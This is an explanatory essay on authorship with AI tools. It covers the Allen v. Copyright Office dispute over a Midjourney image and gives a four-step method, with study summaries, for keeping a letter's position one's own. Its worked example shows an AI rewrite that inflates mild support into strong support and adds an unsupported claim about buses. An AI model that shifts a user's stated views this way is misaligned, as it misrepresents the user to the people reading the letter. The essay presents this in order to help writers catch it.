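The artist Jason Allen has brought a case that raises that question. He used the image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Although he entered more than 600 prompts and finished the picture in Photoshop, the Copyright Office refused to register it as a whole. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) describes the case as undecided in July 2026.

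According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, Allen accuses the U.S. Copyright Office of a double standard. He argues that photographers get copyright even when the camera produces something they didn't expect, so he shouldn't have to control every detail. The government answers that his prompts were ideas, which he communicated to a system that made its own expressive choices. The Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* argues that Midjourney's own documentation shows prompts can't control expression, and that Allen could have registered his Photoshop work if he had agreed to disclaim the rest.

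The government is treating Allen as a patron and Midjourney as the painter he hired. That seems right for one prompt. Someone who types "an opera house in space" leaves open nearly all the choices that shape the image, whereas a photographer chooses where to stand and when to press the shutter, even if she doesn't foresee the bird that flies into the frame. The comparison with a patron is less clearly right for 600 prompts, because Allen kept looking at results and rejecting them, much as a photographer goes through hundreds of frames to find the one she wants.

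Allen would easily pass the approval test, because he turned down hundreds of pictures and so wouldn't have approved just anything. But passing shows only that the final picture was the one he wanted, and a patron who sends a portrait back ten times may also get the portrait he wanted without painting it. To win copyright in the image, Allen has to persuade the court that rejecting pictures was a way of making the final one.

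## How to keep a text one's own while using an assistant

Nora has another letter to write to the council, this time about a proposed 20 mph speed limit on Mill Road. She wants the assistant's help, but she also wants the letter to express her own position. Warnings about bias made no difference in the co-writing experiments, so it probably isn't enough for her to know the risk and stay alert. She can instead work in this order:

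1. *Record the position.* Before she opens the assistant, she writes down what she thinks, how strongly, and why.
2. *Choose the kind of help.* She asks for the smallest contribution that solves her problem.
3. *Compare the result with the record.* She looks for places where the new text claims more, less or something else.
4. *Defend the text without looking at it.* She explains the position and the reasons aloud before she sends the letter.

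Nobody has tested the four steps together. Experiments give some support to the first two. There is good evidence that assistants change what a text claims, which is a reason for the third step, but the way of checking described below and most of the fourth step are based only on good sense.

### Record the position first

The record can be short. Nora rates her support for the speed limit at 60 on a scale from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour). She notes that older people would probably find the road easier to cross, that the buses might run late, and that good figures on bus times would change her mind.

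A writer should work out her own view before she reads an assistant's suggestions, because they tend to arrive early. Bhat and colleagues found that writers often started reading suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the text. But someone who hasn't formed a view can't tell whether her edits are bringing the text closer to it.

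Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, tested an interface that makes people come up with their own ideas before they see any suggestions. They asked 60 people to think of arguments for a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of illness. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the rest only after saving three ideas of their own. On a seven-point scale, the people who had to wait rated their ownership of the result at 5.0, compared with 4.0 for the others. Their ideas also overlapped less with the model's.

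The study's design explains part of the smaller overlap, since these people had at least three ideas before they saw any of the model's. They also listed more ideas on average (5.6 against 3.9), but that difference could be due to chance. The ownership result is more useful to Nora, though it concerns how people felt about a list of arguments, not whether their opinions stayed the same.

#### When there isn't much time

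Starting without an assistant can backfire when a deadline is close. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as a city council member. In the scenario, a company that had contaminated the water was offering a settlement if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of varying quality and wrote an essay on whether to accept. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot for the first third, the last third, all or none of that time. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and judging the sources.

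| Access to the chatbot | Average score with 10 minutes | Average score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The effect of when people got the chatbot clearly depended on how much time they had. With 10 minutes, those who had it from the start did better than those who got it for only the last three minutes or so. With 30 minutes the order reversed, but the differences were small enough that chance could explain them.

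Two other results from the 30-minute groups support writing first and consulting the assistant afterwards. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered the main ideas of about 2.0 of the seven documents, compared with 3.0 for people who never had it. People who got it at the end wrote less one-sided essays than people who worked alone, with about as many arguments. Eight of them had argued only against the settlement before they got the chatbot, and then added about two arguments in its favour on average. Nora could do the same by writing her own case first and then asking the assistant for the best case against it.

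Participants rated their own critical thinking almost the same across the groups. A writer therefore can't rely on her sense of how well she is thinking to decide when to start using the assistant.

#### What the record can't do

People can still change their opinion after writing it down. In one of the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, participants who had stated their views weeks earlier still moved towards the assistant's side. The record may make Nora hold on to her view a little more firmly, but it mainly lets her notice a change and ask what caused it.

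She may have a good reason to change her mind. If the assistant points out that buses on Mill Road rarely reach 20 mph anyway, and she confirms this with the timetable, she can move to 70 and write the new reason beside the old ones. If she feels inclined to say 70 after reading a polished draft but can't name anything she has learned, she should go back to 60.

### Choose the kind of help

An assistant can ask questions, comment on a draft, correct its grammar, reword it, or write the whole text. Each of these generally supplies more of the text than the one before and leaves the user less to decide.

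Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, compared an assistant that asks questions with one that suggests wording. The 401 participants spent at least 15 minutes writing about things they were grateful for or writing a letter to thank someone. When some participants stopped typing for 20 seconds, the assistant asked them a question, such as how a friendship had affected a hobby. For others, it proposed the next words after about one second.

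People who got questions rather than suggested wording claimed more of the ownership when they divided it between themselves and the AI on a slider. The effect was small, since the kind of help accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers. When people rated how far the text felt like their own, the two groups did not reliably differ. People found the suggested wording easier to use, and some overlooked the questions, which appeared in a side panel. Among people who got suggestions, those who accepted more liked the system better but felt less ownership and control.

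So questions may protect a writer's sense of ownership somewhat, though they make the assistant less convenient to use. The study can't show whether they also protect her opinions, because it involved no attempt to change anyone's views on gratitude. They plausibly do, since she has to supply the answers herself. But a question can still be leading, as when "How many accidents would the limit prevent?" presupposes that it would prevent some.

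Asking for comments on a finished draft is another way to get help without borrowing sentences. *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports that writers felt more agency and ownership when the AI attached its comments to particular passages. If Nora wants some of the assistant's wording, she could type it in herself, which would also give her a moment to disagree with it. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* cites research in which people felt more ownership of suggestions they had worked into the text by hand than of those the system had inserted.

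A narrow request is safest for corrections. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) uses one that Nora could copy: "Fix only the grammar, spelling and punctuation of this message." She should still read the result, because even a grammar edit sometimes reverses a claim.

#### Early help or late help?

Some evidence seems to favour using the assistant early. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) cites a study in which AI help harmed perceived authenticity least while people were still exploring ideas, and more when it produced the final draft. This is still compatible with the experiment by Qin and colleagues, who varied whether people had ideas of their own before they explored the model's. Nora can take both studies into account by noting her own ideas, exploring others with the assistant, and then writing the final version herself.

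The same paper cites research suggesting that the best way to divide the work depends on the text. Writers tend to do the planning themselves and accept help with the wording when content matters most, and to do the reverse when their own voice matters most. A letter to the council is mainly about content, so Nora has more to lose by handing over the argument than the wording.

#### Making people stop and think

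Designers can also build the pause into the software with cognitive forcing functions, which are features that interrupt people so that they have to reason before they continue. In the system described in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the assistant makes a plan and a draft, and the user has to answer short questions about the plan before she can review the draft.

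This should make careless acceptance harder. But the user sees the assistant's plan before she answers, so she judges its approach before recording her own. The lock that Qin and colleagues used is closer to what Nora needs, and she can get the same effect by writing her own approach on paper before she looks at the assistant's.

### Compare the result with the record

Nora writes this draft:

> On balance I'm in favour of a 20 mph limit on Mill Road because older people would probably find it easier to cross, though it may slow the buses down and I don't know by how much, so I would like the council to try it for six months first.

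She asks the assistant to make it clearer, and gets this:

> I strongly support a 20 mph limit on Mill Road. It will make crossing safer for older residents, with little effect on buses. I urge the council to begin with a six-month trial.

She likes the rewrite, but she can't conclude much from that, since most writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues liked theirs too. So she asks three friends to place the writer of each version on her scale, without telling them which version is which or what number she recorded.

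| | Draft | Rewrite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 52 | 61 | +9 |
| Ben | 60 | 67 | +7 |
| Carol | 68 | 76 | +8 |
| Average | 60 | 68 | +8 |

The readers place her draft at 60, where she placed herself, and the rewrite at 68. They need to read both versions, because if they had read only the rewrite, she couldn't tell whether the extra eight points came from the assistant or from her own wording in the draft.

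It also helps that the same people read both versions. Asha's and Carol's scores differ by about 15 points on either version, so if one had read the draft and the other the rewrite, the gap would mostly reflect the difference between the readers. Here each friend's score moves by a similar amount in the same direction. Three readers are still very few, and a difference of one or two points would mean nothing. One reader would be worse, since annotators in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) agreed that rewriting seldom changed the meaning of a claim but disagreed about which claims it had changed.

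#### Finding the words responsible

Nora now puts the two versions side by side and marks every change that affects what she is claiming.

| Draft | Rewrite | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "On balance I'm in favour" | "I strongly support" | Mild support became strong support |
| "would probably" | "will" | The doubt disappeared |
| "easier to cross" | "crossing safer" | A claim about convenience became one about accidents |
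| "may slow the buses down and I don't know by how much" | "little effect on buses" | An open question became a fact she has no evidence for |
| "try it for six months first and see" | "begin with a six-month trial" | The trial now sounds like the first stage of a permanent limit |

To find out which change matters most, she can undo the changes one at a time and ask her friends again after each. Suppose that restoring the doubt about the buses brings the average down to 64, and restoring "on balance" brings it to 61. Those two phrases then account for most of the shift. The split is approximate, because the effect of one phrase can depend on the rest of the paragraph and her friends may answer less carefully as they tire.

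In practice, she can skip the second round and restore all five. She doesn't have to give up the improvements, since the shorter sentences were not what made her sound more certain:

> On balance, I support a 20 mph limit on Mill Road. It would probably make crossing easier for older residents. It may also slow the buses, and I don't know by how much, so I would like the council to try it for six months first.

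If she has no willing readers, the side-by-side comparison is still worth doing. She can check whether the rewrite removed words of doubt, strengthened verbs, added facts or dropped objections. The claims matter more than the number, because a rewrite could replace her worry about buses with one about cyclists and leave the number at exactly 60.

Telling the assistant to preserve her position may help, but such instructions had little effect in the study by Röttger and colleagues, so she still needs to make the comparison.

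### Defend the text without looking at it

Before sending the letter, Nora closes it and explains aloud, to someone else or to herself, what she wants, why she wants it, and what the best objection is. If she can't explain a sentence in the letter, she finds out the reason for it or takes it out.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that people lose track of texts they write with AI. The researchers divided 54 people from Boston-area universities into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays using ChatGPT, one using a search engine with AI answers excluded, and one with no help. Everyone attended three sessions over four months and had 20 minutes for each essay, on a question such as whether true loyalty requires unconditional support.

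After each essay, the researchers asked participants to quote a sentence from it and say how much of it was theirs. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* gives these counts out of 18:

| Group | Quoted correctly, session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Claimed full ownership, session 1 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Search engine | 15 | 16 | 16 | 6 | 17 |
| No help | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 18 |

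The gap in quoting in the first session is too large to attribute to chance, even with groups this small. But it mostly closed in the second session, when participants knew the question was coming. Perhaps they paid more attention to the text, or just memorised a sentence. If they paid more attention, deciding in advance to defend a letter might make Nora read it more carefully.

The ownership results are more mixed than the headline claim that ChatGPT users felt the least ownership of their essays. In the first session, fewer people claimed full ownership in the search engine group than in the ChatGPT group. However, three ChatGPT users said the essay wasn't theirs at all, and nobody in the other groups did.

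#### The swap

Eighteen people came back for a fourth session. Nine switched from using ChatGPT to writing without help, and the other nine did the reverse. Each chose a topic they had already written about. Seven people in one group quoted their essay correctly, but only one did in the other.

What the result means depends on which group couldn't quote. If it was the people now using ChatGPT, the tool affects memory for the text it helps to write. If it was the people who had used ChatGPT before, the effect outlasts the tool. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, point out that the original paper names one group in its results section and the other in its discussion. Until someone resolves this, the result from the swap can't support the claim that using ChatGPT leaves people with a lasting "cognitive debt".

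#### The brain measurements

Kosmyna and colleagues also recorded participants' brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. They report that signals from different parts of the brain were most strongly connected in people who wrote without help and least connected in people who used ChatGPT.

Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also object that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without making clear how they had corrected for this. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 uncorrected tests would give about 50 false positives even if the groups were identical. Because the researchers counted connections that were stronger in one group than another, a low count doesn't show that a group's brains were less active overall.

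Even a reliable difference in brain connectivity would be hard to interpret. Kosmyna told Scientific American (*Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*) that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can be a sign of deep engagement or of overload. The researchers' website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, lists other limits, including that they tested only one AI product and only essays in an educational setting.

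The researchers asked participants to summarise their main arguments but, according to Stanković and colleagues, didn't report the answers, which would have been the most relevant part of the study for Nora. A writer who can't recite a sentence may still understand her case well, so Nora should test herself on her reasons rather than her wording.

In *Doom Researching*, Adhikari (2026) predicts that fluent AI explanations make people feel they understand more than they do, especially if they never have to explain the subject in their own words. This is a plausible reason for the fourth step, but Adhikari has no data on this hypothesis yet.

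### Help that builds a skill and help that replaces it

The procedure protects each letter, but over many letters an assistant can also change how well Nora argues without it. Its help builds her skill if she still does the hard part and learns to do it better, for example by working out an answer after the assistant points out that she hasn't addressed the objection about buses. If the assistant writes the answer for her, its help replaces that skill.

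*Cognitive Debt* (2026) puts this distinction into an economic model. It measures substitution as the fraction of demanding steps that a person hands over to AI. That fraction is zero if she uses AI only as a tutor, a checker or a source of feedback and still has to reason for herself. Her debt is the work she has produced with AI that she couldn't reproduce, check or correct alone.

Nora's assisted letters might be equally good whether the assistant is building her skill at arguing or replacing it, so the test is again how well she argues without help. She could write one letter a month unaided and keep it for comparison. If her skill is growing, she should start raising the objection about buses before the assistant does. If the assistant is replacing it, her unaided letters may take longer or give fewer reasons.

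There is some evidence that students use AI in place of their own work. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them, and later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so other changes in how they studied may have contributed.

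A defender of the extended mind thesis might object that testing Nora without her assistant is like testing Otto without his notebook. That is a fair objection for skills she will never need on her own, and she may be happy to let her spelling get worse. But she has to answer questions at council meetings, so she needs to be able to argue without the assistant.

### What it costs, and who should shorten it

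For a one-page letter, the record might take five minutes, the comparison ten and the defence five, not counting the time her friends spend. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, people who had to think of their own ideas first averaged about 12 minutes and the others under 10, but times varied so much that this difference could be due to chance.

The larger drawback is that Nora saves less time. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) found that people finished argumentative essays significantly faster when the AI did most of the writing than when they worked alone or led the work themselves. A writer who follows all four steps gives up much of that advantage. This is reasonable for a letter that may affect a road for twenty years, but not for an email to move a dentist's appointment. For most things in between, a one-sentence record and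 a quick check for lost doubts are enough.

Even the first step is too hard for some people. Someone writing in her second language may want an assistant because she knows exactly what she thinks but can't put it into good English. She can record her position in her first language and have the assistant work from that. To check the result, she can ask a bilingual friend, or failing that a different tool, to translate it back. This advice is based only on common sense. Bui's and Zhi's teams recruited people who were fluent in English, so their findings may not hold for her.

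Writing a first draft can also be the main obstacle for people with dyslexia. Researchers have built tools for them, such as the email assistant in *LaMPost* (2022). A dyslexic writer could dictate the record and have a computer read both versions aloud, since small changes in wording are easy to miss on the page. She may find the spoken defence the easiest of the four steps.

This would be hardest for Otto, who can't explain a letter from memory. His failure wouldn't show that the letter's position isn't his. He should defend it with his notebook open at the page where he wrote what he thought before asking the assistant for help.
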